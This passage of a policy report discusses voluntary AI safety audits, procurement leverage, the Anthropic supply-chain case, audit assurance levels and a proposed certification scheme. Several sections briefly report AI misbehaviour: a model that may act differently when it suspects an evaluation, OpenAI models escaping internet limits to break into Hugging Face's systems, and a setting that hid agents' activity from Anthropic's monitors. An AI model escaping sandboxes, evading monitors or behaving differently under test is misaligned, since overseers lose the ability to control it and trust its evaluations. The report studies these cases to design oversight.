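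By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and will "aim" to have held a board committee meeting on its compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the commitments remain voluntary and that auditors have no deadline for finishing.

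So each company can hire its auditor a month before writing the standards the auditor will apply. FedRAMP and CMMC instead started from controls that NIST had already published. The Accord's order has some merit, because an auditor who arrives early can warn that a proposed standard is too vague to test, and the companies can start now instead of waiting years for an official list. But they risk settling the auditor's fee, access and scope before anyone knows how much work the job requires. An auditor who later finds that it needs three times as long, or needs to see the training logs, will have to renegotiate with its client.

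An auditor that helps write the standards will also be judging its own advice. Under CMMC, an assessor has to wait three years before assessing a contractor it helped prepare. The reported text of the Accord has no such rule.

The standards are "internal", so each company writes its own. A developer could promise to run one short test for biological risks before each release, run it every time, and get a clean audit. A rival that promised 20 tests and missed two would look worse despite running 18. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards, which would help if those are specific enough that a company could fail to meet them.

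The Accord requires an "independent" auditor, but the signatories didn't define the word, and the company chooses and hires the auditor, as under FedRAMP and CMMC. The signatories also didn't promise access to unreleased models. The controls are supposed to work during training, and an auditor who sees only the finished product can't check that. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), the chief executive of an assessment firm saw a "giant loophole" in the deal and asked who audits the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments, so it would profit from an accreditation rule, but the question is a good one because the Accord has no equivalent of the FedRAMP office or the Cyber AB, which accredit their assessors.

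A bad finding may also stay within the company. Under the Accord, the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, whereas a 3PAO's report goes to an agency official. The signatories wrote that the four layers would give customers and the public confidence in the technology, but they did not commit to showing either group the auditors' findings.

### How purchasing makes a voluntary promise binding

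The government can make a promise like the Accord binding without a new law by writing it into its purchases. Tillipman describes three ways this happens. Congress can set a purchasing standard, as it did when it required federal agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Vendors found it cheaper to build accessible products for everyone than to maintain a separate federal version. The president can issue an order that officials turn into contract clauses. Or a single agency can start favoring vendors that take part.

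An agency buying a chatbot could score bids out of 100 and give five points to vendors with an outside safety auditor. No vendor would have to hire one, but a vendor without an auditor that lost by three points would probably have one for its next bid. Once every serious bidder has an auditor, the agency can require one without losing any of them. If the winner's contract includes a promise to keep its auditor, the agency may be able to end the contract when the company breaks that promise, and a company that hides the breach can face a False Claims Act suit. FedRAMP developed in a similar way. It began as White House guidance, became a practical condition of selling cloud services to federal agencies, and was later written into statute.

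Agencies already use contract clauses to control AI models' output. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that prioritize accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality, as Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* explains. The White House budget office followed with guidance on "Unbiased AI Principles", and the Energy Department told its contracting officers to put an AI clause in covered contracts. According to Tillipman, the department treats compliance as "material" to a vendor's eligibility for award and payment. Treating it as material would help the government bring a False Claims Act case against a vendor that hid a violation.

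The clause also passes to subcontractors at every level. If a software company builds a model into a product for an Energy Department contractor, the model's developer can expect the same terms in its own agreement, even if it has no federal contracts.

Government contract requirements are a powerful way to set standards for AI vendors, but they can impose bad standards as easily as good ones. For example, whether a chatbot counts as ideologically neutral depends heavily on who is judging. A vendor that certifies neutrality can't know in advance which answers an official will object to, and an official who wants to end the contract can easily find one.

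Trump also issued a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, in June 2026. It directs defense and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with the memorandum's AI policies, including contracts on which such a company is only a subcontractor. A vendor could therefore lose a contract because of its conduct elsewhere, even if it met every term of that contract.

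### Anthropic and the "supply chain risk" label

In early 2026 a dispute between the Department of Defense and Anthropic tested how far the government can push a vendor to change its terms of use. Anthropic had loosened its rules for national security customers but kept its prohibitions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to put "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company three days to accept the language. Anthropic refused on February 26, according to the timeline in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

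On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that using Anthropic's model, Claude, in the department's systems posed a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic products removed as soon as practical and within 180 days. A government-wide order also required agencies to stop using the company's technology.

Hegseth relied on a 2018 law meant to keep dangerous technology out of government systems. It defines supply chain risk as the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to spy on, deny or disrupt its use. The law lets an agency bar its contractors from using a supplier for the agency's work, which goes well beyond declining to buy. The agency head must first find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

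On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation two to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic admits to building restrictions into Claude, and that those restrictions had stopped Claude "on more than one occasion" from doing tasks government users requested. There had also been a disagreement over whether the contract barred Claude's use in a military operation already under way overseas. The department was therefore unsure whether the product would work when it was needed. The majority rejected Anthropic's free speech claim because it believed the department had acted over a refused contract term, not over the company's support for AI regulation.

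On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argues that Hegseth skipped the advance notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with a decision by a federal court in California. In August, that court found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

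The two sides disagree most about motive. "Sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" suggest an enemy, such as a foreign supplier hiding a back door, whereas Anthropic had openly told the department what it would not allow. The department's best answer is that "otherwise manipulate" doesn't mention malice, and that software refusing a commander's order causes the same practical problem even if the vendor meant well. Still, the majority's reading is very broad, because almost every AI vendor trains its models to refuse some requests and almost every software company can change its product after selling it.

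The arguments about notice are more evenly balanced. The law allows an agency to act first and explain later if the need is urgent, and the majority found that Anthropic got prompt notice and a fair chance to respond afterward. A removal period of up to 180 days seems long for an emergency, but removing software from military systems may be slow even when the reason is urgent.

Outside groups filed 15 briefs for Anthropic, including one from former military service secretaries and one from employees of OpenAI and Google, and one brief for the department. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, argues that the ruling leaves contractors unsure what the government may treat as a risk. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, published on November 20, 2026, Morse expects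 the full court to take the case, because that court has reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

The ruling creates a problem for any safety certificate tied to government purchasing. A safety assessor will want to see a model refuse some requests, such as those for help with a biological weapon. Under the majority's reasoning, a vendor's ability to build in refusals can be evidence of a security risk. A company could pass a safety assessment and lose its defense business because of the same feature. The conflict would be smaller if the government and the vendor agreed beforehand on exactly which requests a model will refuse, since much of the department's case rested on uncertainty about what the model would refuse.

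Other vendors watched this happen, which Tillipman thinks helps explain why the large developers welcomed a June order that could not compel them. Anthropic itself signed the Accord four days after losing in court, but it had publicly favored AI regulation for years, so the timing alone proves little. The case also shows the limits of buying power, since Anthropic did not give up its two prohibitions to keep the department's business.

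### The buyer's other interests

If the government tests models itself or pays the assessors, vendors lose their influence over the people judging them. But the government has its own reasons to want a particular result. The Department of Defense wanted a model without certain restrictions. FedRAMP gave AI services a priority route and had also promised to encourage agencies to adopt them.

The White House has political ties to the companies as well. In 2025, people who run or invest in AI companies were among the biggest individual donors to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who signed the Accord for the company, and his wife together gave the committee $25 million. On the day of the signing, the administration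 launched an AI tool for government services at an event whose program listed Google, SpaceX and Meta among the sponsors.

The donations were public, and there is no evidence that they got OpenAI gentler terms, since all six companies signed the same document. Favoritism would be harder to rule out in individual decisions. An official who clears a donor's model or labels a critic's model a risk may have good technical reasons, but outsiders can't confirm that if the tests are secret. Trump has said he may create a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools. He hasn't said who would sit on it, or whether people with a stake in the companies could.

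## Proposals for auditing frontier AI developers

The White House Accord requires each company to hire an outside auditor but doesn't define an audit. Eight months before the signing, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defined one as an outside party using deep, secure access to a developer's nonpublic information to verify what the company says about safety and security, and to judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. If an audit only verified claims, a company that claimed only to have "thought about safety" could pass.

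The proposal covers developers whose general-purpose models are no more than a year behind the best available. Some of its authors work for organizations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which would get more work if governments adopted the proposal.

### What the auditors would examine

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assess the whole company, because an accurate finding about one model can mislead people about the rest of the company. An auditor might clear a developer's main chatbot while its engineers use a more powerful internal version with fewer safeguards. A company might also protect the service its customers use but leave its model weights exposed.

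The audit would cover four risks: deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by the AI, theft or tampering, and harms that emerge from use, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Auditors would study the models, the computing hardware, and how the company makes decisions. Hardware records matter because a large amount of unexplained computing could mean the company has trained a model the auditors never saw.

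Auditors would also test versions of the model without safeguards, to learn what it could do if those safeguards failed. To protect trade secrets, they might work in the developer's offices on its computers. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditors would count the refusal against it, which FedRAMP did not do with GCC High.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

An AI Assurance Level (AAL) indicates how much confidence an audit can justify. It does not rate the developer, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. Brundage and colleagues call their cost estimates very uncertain.

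| Level | Scope | Access | Duration | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One AI system and the decisions about it | Several versions of the model, some internal documents, a few interviews | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems, plus company practices | Part of the models' inner workings, samples of training logs, computing records, staff in several departments | At least several months | $1 million or more |
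| AAL-3, high | All company activities | Full model internals, training data, and any process or decision | Several years | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | All company activities, including attempts to deceive auditors | Everything in AAL-3, plus tamper-evident records, hardware tests and short-notice inspections | Continuous | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the auditor tests for dangerous abilities but relies mostly on the company's own account of how it operates. In one of the proposal's sample findings, three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system "can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". A buyer could conclude that the auditor found nothing glaring in that one system, but would learn little about the company's other models. The auditor would probably miss anything the company deliberately hid.

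An AAL-2 audit relies mainly on direct evidence. The auditors rerun some of the developer's own tests, ask staff how they actually decide to release a model, and confirm that customers are using the version the auditors examined. A buyer could conclude that the developer followed its stated procedures in the areas the auditors sampled. The audit would probably expose a developer that had carelessly overstated its safeguards, but not one that was carefully hiding a training run.

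At AAL-3, auditors watch the company for years and can look into anything. A buyer could conclude that the auditors know about every major training run and release, and that the certificate will stop being valid if something important changes. The main remaining risk is sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the auditors' monitoring tools.

AAL-4 is for people who assume the company will cheat if it can. Several audit teams work separately, make unannounced visits, and destroy samples of computer hardware to look for tampering. A buyer could rely on the result even if the developer had tried hard to deceive the auditors. One suggested use is verifying a safety agreement between the United States and China. An agency buying a tool for drafting letters needs far less assurance.

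The proposal recommends AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 soon for the leading ones. It says AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only with heavy investment. It also recommends that governments require an audit at a specified level before buying AI for sensitive work, such as health care and defense.

Access matters more than time in this scheme, as it did in the GCC High review. Cost is a smaller problem than in CMMC. The cheapest audit would cost roughly three to six times the Defense Department's estimate for a small contractor's assessment, but frontier developers are much richer than those contractors. The paper acknowledges that a small startup might still give up on a product because of the expense.

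### Who would do the auditing

Brundage and colleagues base much of their advice on failures in other industries. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. The firm could therefore be checking work it had helped design, and it had a strong reason to keep the client happy. Aviation regulators let Boeing itself certify 96 percent of the 737 MAX's parts. Two crashes of the plane killed 346 people. In internal surveys, 39 percent of the Boeing employees who represented the regulator reported "undue pressure" from management.

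The proposal would therefore bar lead auditors from owning shares in the developer, keep auditing separate from consulting, and require a waiting period before people move between auditor and developer. It would also discourage auditors from depending on one client. In other fields, the threshold for concern is often 10 or 15 percent of a firm's annual fees. The proposal acknowledges that this would be hard to meet in frontier AI auditing. An auditor that worked only for the six Accord signatories, and earned the same from each, would get about 17 percent of its fees from each.

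They say that an auditor's fee must never depend on the result, but that this isn't enough because the auditor may still want to be hired again. They mention insurers, a regulator-run fund and an industry levy as other sources of money, but don't choose among them. They would forbid the developer to pay only at AAL-3. The audits that are practical now could therefore keep the FedRAMP and CMMC arrangement, in which the vendor pays its assessor.

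Auditors are also scarce, and each audit would need experts in fields as different as biology and computer security. The paper estimated that specialist safety evaluators had only a few hundred full-time employees working on frontier AI, including 21 to 50 at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research. It proposes tiered accreditation, part-time work for academics, and teams that combine several firms. It also calls for a nonprofit, modeled on the board that oversees US financial auditors, that could inspect AI auditors and revoke their credentials.

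### What RAND found in other industries

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study for the nonprofit research organization RAND, looked more systematically at how the United States makes private companies improve their security. Its cases include FedRAMP, the defense contract clause that CMMC enforces, and rules for chemical plants, the electric grid, nuclear reactors, classified work, health records and payment cards. The researchers also reviewed published literature and interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity.

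They concluded that a security program needs capable leadership, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and consequences for failing. Their cases show what happens when one of these is weak:

- The health department at first relied mainly on companies' own assessments of how they protected patient records. When it began auditing a sample, it found widespread violations.
- The same department's investigative staff shrank by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and data breaches rose.
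- Some scanning tools for the payment card industry missed known weaknesses, so companies with serious flaws received certificates.
- The government went more than a decade without updating its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants.

The payment card case is particularly relevant to FedRAMP 20x, because it shows that an automated check can be independent and still be wrong.

Mitch and colleagues offer four options for AI and rate the level of security each would likely provide. Congress could require security standards for high-risk developers, enforced by government inspectors and fines (high). FedRAMP could authorize developers whose models agencies use (medium). The industry could set up its own certification body (medium-low), or companies could simply cooperate with the government (low). Mitch and colleagues don't recommend one option for every situation, because the choice depends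 on how dangerous policymakers think AI could become.

The ratings are judgments because too little public data exists to show which of the older programs produced the best security. Few interviewees were current employees of AI developers.

The FedRAMP option comes closest to a purchasing requirement for AI. A developer would choose an accredited assessor, FedRAMP would grant an authorization for a period such as two years, and major model updates would trigger a reassessment. This would repeat the payment problem and give much more work to an already understaffed office. It would also cover only threats such as theft and tampering, because RAND was studying how to secure models rather than how they behave.

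### Why testing a model is different

An assessor who checks the same encryption setting twice should get the same result, but a model can give two different answers to the same question because the software usually picks its words partly at random. A test of a model therefore measures how often it fails, and someone has to decide what failure rate is acceptable.

Suppose an agency wants to know how often a model obeys malicious instructions hidden in documents. A tester tries 299 different documents, and the model ignores the instructions every time. If the true failure rate were 1 percent, the chance of a clean result on each document would be 99 percent, and the chance of 299 clean results in a row would be:

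0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495

A model that fails 1 percent of the time has just under a 5 percent chance of completing 299 runs without a failure, so a tester who sees 299 clean runs can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 clean runs, and ruling out 1 in 10,000 takes almost 30,000. As a rule of thumb, the number of clean runs needed is three divided by the failure rate. If the model fails once, the tester needs 473 runs instead of 299 to support the same claim about a 1 percent rate.

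Even a low failure rate may not be reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. An attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts against a model that fails once in 1,000 has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The calculation also assumes that the tests are a random sample of what the model will face. Attackers look for the documents most likely to work, so a tester has to search for weaknesses as well as count failures.

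The result also applies only to the version and setup tested. A developer can change a model's behavior without changing the underlying model, by giving it a new tool, loosening a filter or rewriting its standing instructions. Brundage and colleagues report that some providers have switched to a weaker version without telling anyone when their systems were overloaded. They want certificates to list the conditions they depend on and to be downgraded automatically when those conditions change. That would be much stricter than FedRAMP's rules on changes, but there is no agreement yet on how large a change should trigger a new audit.

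A model may also behave better because it recognizes a test. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. A model can consider this possibility without acting differently. But if it does act differently, running more of the same tests won't help, because they would show only how it behaves when it suspects a test.

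### Four things a certificate could cover

People often talk about certifying "an AI system", but a certificate could cover four different things.

| Subject of the certificate | What an auditor would examine | What a buyer would learn | What would make it outdated |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's security | Networks, staff access, storage of model weights | How well the company prevents theft and tampering | New systems or access rules |
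| The developer's safety procedures | Release decisions, incident records, staff interviews | Whether the company does what it promised | New policies or managers |
| A model version | The behavior of one named version | How often it failed particular tests | A new version |
| A product built on the model | The model together with its instructions, tools, filters and data | How it behaves in the buyer's setting | A change to any of those parts |

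CMMC resembles a certificate for the developer's security, although it covers only the parts of a company's network that matter for government information. FedRAMP approves a product but examines only its security. Neither resembles a certificate for safety procedures or for a model version. The Accord's auditors would mostly examine procedures, and the Commerce Department's testers mostly examine model versions.

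These differences matter when a contractor builds on another company's model, for example to make a chatbot that answers questions about veterans' benefits and can change a person's payment details. The developer may have tested the model thoroughly, but those tests could not cover the contractor's instructions or the connection to the payment system. Testing only the chatbot would also leave a gap, because the contractor can't see how the developer trained the model or whether someone tampered with it.

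### The audits so far

In 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that two of its Claude models would sabotage people's work. METR saw nonpublic evidence and could say publicly whether Anthropic's redactions were reasonable. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits. OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models that year, but they are not independent auditors because they compete with each other.

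Outside evaluators began working inside the companies in 2026. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes the first case, in March, when one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The evaluator found several previously unknown weaknesses. Changing a single setting could mislabel an agent's activity, making the monitors much less likely to check it. METR said that someone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems would have been very unlikely to spot this. The review was valuable, but it covered only part of the monitoring and not the rest of the company.

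In an accident during internal tests in July 2026, OpenAI's models got around limits on internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, then spent six days at OpenAI's offices. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the researchers could investigate only seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI remove nonpublic information from their report. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which Charnock and colleagues describe as often unreliable.

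Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the finished model just before release could not have caught this incident, because it happened much earlier in development. This is a good argument for putting evaluators inside the company, although Apollo Research wants to do that work itself.

In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving it and would publish its results. The company was also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed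 the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fell short of employee-level access.

Critics also doubt that the evaluators are independent. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not a meaningful check, because it is small and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. The paper quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR deserves credit for disclosing these ties, and its March findings show that it can criticize a developer, but they don't show what it would do if a finding threatened a major release.

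### Auditing before the standards are ready

According to Charnock and colleagues, developers worry that evaluators will learn trade secrets, take up employees' time, and produce records that a court could later demand. One court, for example, ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Supervised access and agreed rules for redaction can reduce some of these risks. The fear of embarrassment is harder to accommodate, because an audit is useful only if it can report findings that embarrass the company.

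A more serious objection is that there is no settled standard for a good audit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little consensus on how outside assessors should work, what they should cover, or how they should disclose results. It also warns that client pressure can lead assessors to favor quick numerical tests over slower investigations. A certificate based on such tests could give buyers unwarranted confidence, and a rule requiring it could keep weak methods in use.

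Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied their access to a model, the number of questions they could ask and their computing power. When the auditors estimated whether a model treated two groups differently, more questions and computing power helped more than greater access. Access was decisive when they had to detect a developer that had secretly swapped in the model's answer to a different question. Both experiments used simple models that the researchers had built, so the exact results may not apply to a frontier model. But they suggest that auditors should decide what they want to find out before negotiating over access.

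Charnock and colleagues note that Illinois' SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with its safety requirements. An auditor can check whether a company published a safety plan and followed it, even if experts disagree about what the plan should say. Such audits would be useful, but they have the same gap as the Accord, because a company could pass with a weak plan.

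The lack of standards is a much stronger objection to certificates than to audits. METR showed that one setting could hide an agent from Anthropic's monitors, and Anthropic fixed the problem, without an agreed standard. But to certify that the monitoring was adequate, METR would have needed to know how many such weaknesses were acceptable and how hard to look for others.

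## Designing a certification scheme for AI models

A certification scheme could require outside auditors to certify both a model and the product built on it before federal agencies use them for sensitive work. The auditors would need published criteria, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet written a detailed set that the field accepts. The scheme could start with narrow claims that an auditor can test, such as how often a specific version of a model obeys instructions hidden in a document. Even before better criteria exist, officials can decide who pays the auditor, what happens when evidence is missing, and when a certificate lapses. FedRAMP and CMMC both began with detailed NIST standards, and most of their problems came from these other rules.

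### Few developers, many versions

CMMC had to reach tens of thousands of contractors. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, but each may release several versions a year, and hundreds of other companies can build products on them. A backlog in AI certification would therefore come from the number of versions and products to certify.

With so few developers, officials could ask each one for its release plans and line up auditors in advance. But auditors would also depend more on each client. A C3PAO that loses a machine shop as a client can look for another among thousands, while an AI auditor that loses a frontier developer may be unable to replace it. A scheme that copied CMMC's payment rules would therefore probably have a worse capture problem than CMMC.

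### Who chooses and pays the auditor

As FedRAMP has shrunk, agencies have relied more on assessors paid by the vendors, one of three lessons for federal AI adoption that ProPublica drew in 2026. The best evidence on how to fix this comes from a two-year experiment involving factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and describe it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

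Since 1996, Gujarat had required heavily polluting plants to choose and pay an outside auditor to measure their emissions three times a year. The rules included safeguards often proposed for AI auditing. An audit firm could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, its teams had to requalify every two years, and it could lose its certification for a false report. These safeguards didn't work. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

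The sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that needed an audit from a private firm. The researchers chose 233 at random for a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
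- In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at some plants under the old system and found widespread misreporting. For particulates, an important air pollutant, auditors had reported 7 percent of plants above the legal limit, but the engineers found 59 percent. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with 19 percent of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

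The new system cut these false reports by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from using better auditors.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the drop was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. They had the most to fear because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for extreme violations. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The average also depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the top 1 percent of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers tentatively estimated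 costs of $1,300 and benefits of $7,300 per plant.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect pay, and auditors whose work the engineers had recently rechecked became more accurate even at plants under the old system, which hints that both incentive pay and rechecks helped. The researchers also argue that the parts depend on one another. Lenient auditors still win business if the plant chooses its auditor, even when a fund pays the fee. An auditor whose work nobody rechecks can pocket a higher fee and keep inventing readings.

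An AI scheme should therefore adopt all of the Gujarat measures. A certification office, independent of the agencies that buy AI, would assign the auditor, fix the fee in advance and pay it from a fund that vendors contribute to. A second team would repeat a sample of the tests. Rechecking was harder in Gujarat because a factory's emissions change from day to day, whereas an AI developer can keep an exact copy of a model version for both teams to test. A judgment, such as whether managers take safety warnings seriously, is much harder to recheck.

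Random assignment carries over less well. Gujarat had about 40 audit firms to draw from, and AI might have four. Once the office excludes firms with conflicts of interest, only one may be left. The developer still couldn't dismiss that firm for a harsh report, which is probably most of the benefit. Assignments would also have to last two or three years, because an auditor needs time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues think longer assignments may suit complex work such as financial auditing, but longer assignments also give an auditor more time to grow friendly with its client. The researchers also warn that results could fade beyond two years if the people doing the rechecks start colluding with the auditors.

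Developers' main objection would probably be confidentiality. They would have to open their models and records to a firm they did not choose, which may also be auditing a competitor, and each recheck would give another team access. The office could let a developer reject an auditor for a documented conflict of interest or poor security, but not pick the replacement. Information could still leak even if auditors worked only on the developer's premises, and one serious leak could turn every developer against the scheme. A sensible scheme would limit most rechecks to repeating numerical tests, which expose fewer secrets, and save deeper ones for the riskiest models.

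### When evidence is missing

A scheme also needs a rule that missing evidence leads to refusal, because a government-paid auditor wouldn't have produced the diagrams that were missing from GCC High. The certification office would publish a list of required evidence before anyone applied and give each applicant one chance to fill any gaps. If anything on the list was still missing after 90 days, the office would refuse the application and publish the reason for other agencies to see.

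Brundage and colleagues point to financial auditing as a precedent, because its standards specify what auditors should conclude when a company withholds evidence. They also want an independent mediator to settle disputes over access quickly. That would help a developer with a genuine complaint, such as Microsoft's about FedRAMP's vague instructions.

This rule would sometimes exclude a good product because its developer keeps poor records. To avoid excluding every product, officials should require only what a competent developer can supply. This might include testing logs, records of computing use, a list of every tool the model can operate, and unrestricted test access to the version on sale.

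Getting officials to stick to a refusal is hard, as FedRAMP's reversal on GCC High showed. Once many people depend on a product, an office can no longer realistically refuse it.

### Provisional use with an end date

ProPublica's first lesson is to be wary of free offers. In the early 2020s, Microsoft offered the government a "free" security upgrade and pledged $150 million in technical services. Once agencies had installed the upgrade, switching to a competitor would have been cumbersome and costly, so they had little choice but to pay for the more expensive subscription afterward. A former Microsoft salesperson called the plan "successful beyond what any of us could have imagined". Microsoft says its only goal was to answer an urgent request from the administration. In 2025, AI companies made agencies similar offers, with ChatGPT priced at $1, Gemini at 47 cents and Grok at 42 cents.

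Agencies learn a lot from such trials, so the office should not ban them. It could permit provisional use for 12 months, with permission ending automatically if the product has not been certified by then. Until the product is certified, an agency could give it to no more than 5 percent of its staff and would have to keep sensitive records out of it. The vendor would state the full price in advance and agree to help move the agency's data elsewhere.

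The cap on users probably matters more than the end date. In an agency of 40,000 people, the cap would limit the trial to 2,000, who could go back to their old tools without much disruption. If all 40,000 had reorganized their work around the product, the agency head would ask for an extension and probably get one. FedRAMP's Class A has a 12-month limit but no such cap.

Officials do move deadlines, as they did with CMMC, but a deadline for one product is easier to enforce than one that applies to a whole industry on the same day. The office could allow an emergency extension if the agency's head signed it and published the reason. The drawback of this rule is that agencies would wait up to a year to give most of their staff a tool that may turn out to be excellent, and a new vendor would wait as long for its first large sale.

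### Tiers by risk, and certificates that products inherit

The government already sorts its computer systems by how much damage a breach could do. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker, 2024), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends doing the same for AI. It criticizes White House guidance that set the same minimum requirements for an AI-controlled sorting arm on an assembly line and an AI-guided seeker on a missile.

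A product's tier should depend on what it can do and whom it could hurt. A tool for drafting press releases could be low-risk, a chatbot that answers questions about veterans' benefits medium-risk, and a chatbot that can change a veteran's payment details high-risk. Vendors of low-risk products would sign a public statement about their product, and the office would check a random tenth of these statements.

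The benefits chatbot might come from a company with 12 employees that builds on someone else's model. The company cannot audit that model, so its product should inherit the developer's certificate. The company would then have to provide evidence only for the parts it controls: the chatbot's instructions, tools, filters and data. Small defense contractors already do something similar when they share a certified provider's network.

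If products can inherit a model's certification, any flaw that auditors miss in the model will also be in every product built on it. A shared FedRAMP authorization spreads mistakes in the same way. A product can also fail even if each of its parts passed its own audit, so auditors would have to test each high-risk product as a whole. A product should lose its inherited certificate if the company that makes it retrains the model. Companies that build on a model whose developer never applied would have no certificate to inherit, which would give an advantage to developers that can afford certification.

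### A worked example

There is no public count of the model versions and products that would need a certificate, so the numbers here are assumptions. Suppose eight developers each release two major and four minor versions a year, and agencies want to use 300 products. A full audit takes 2,000 hours, or five people working for ten weeks. There are 150 qualified auditors, about half of the "few hundred" specialists that Brundage and colleagues estimated, and each spends 1,200 hours a year on audits. Second teams repeat a fifth of the work.

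| Audits needed in a year | Number | Hours each without tiers | Hours each with tiers and inheritance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major model versions | 16 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Minor model versions | 32 | 2,000 | 300 |
| High-risk products | 30 | 2,000 | 800 |
| Medium-risk products | 90 | 2,000 | 200 |
| Low-risk products | 180 | 2,000 | 100, for one in ten |
| **Total hours, including rechecks** | | **835,200** | **102,480** |
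| **Auditors needed** | | **696** | **85** |

The 150 auditors can work 180,000 hours a year. Without tiers, that is enough for 75 audits, so 273 of the 348 applicants would still be waiting at the end of the first year. The last applicant would wait another 3.6 years, by which time its model would probably be obsolete. With tiers and inheritance, the audits would take 57 percent of the available hours. Short queues would still form when several developers released models in the same month, but they would clear.

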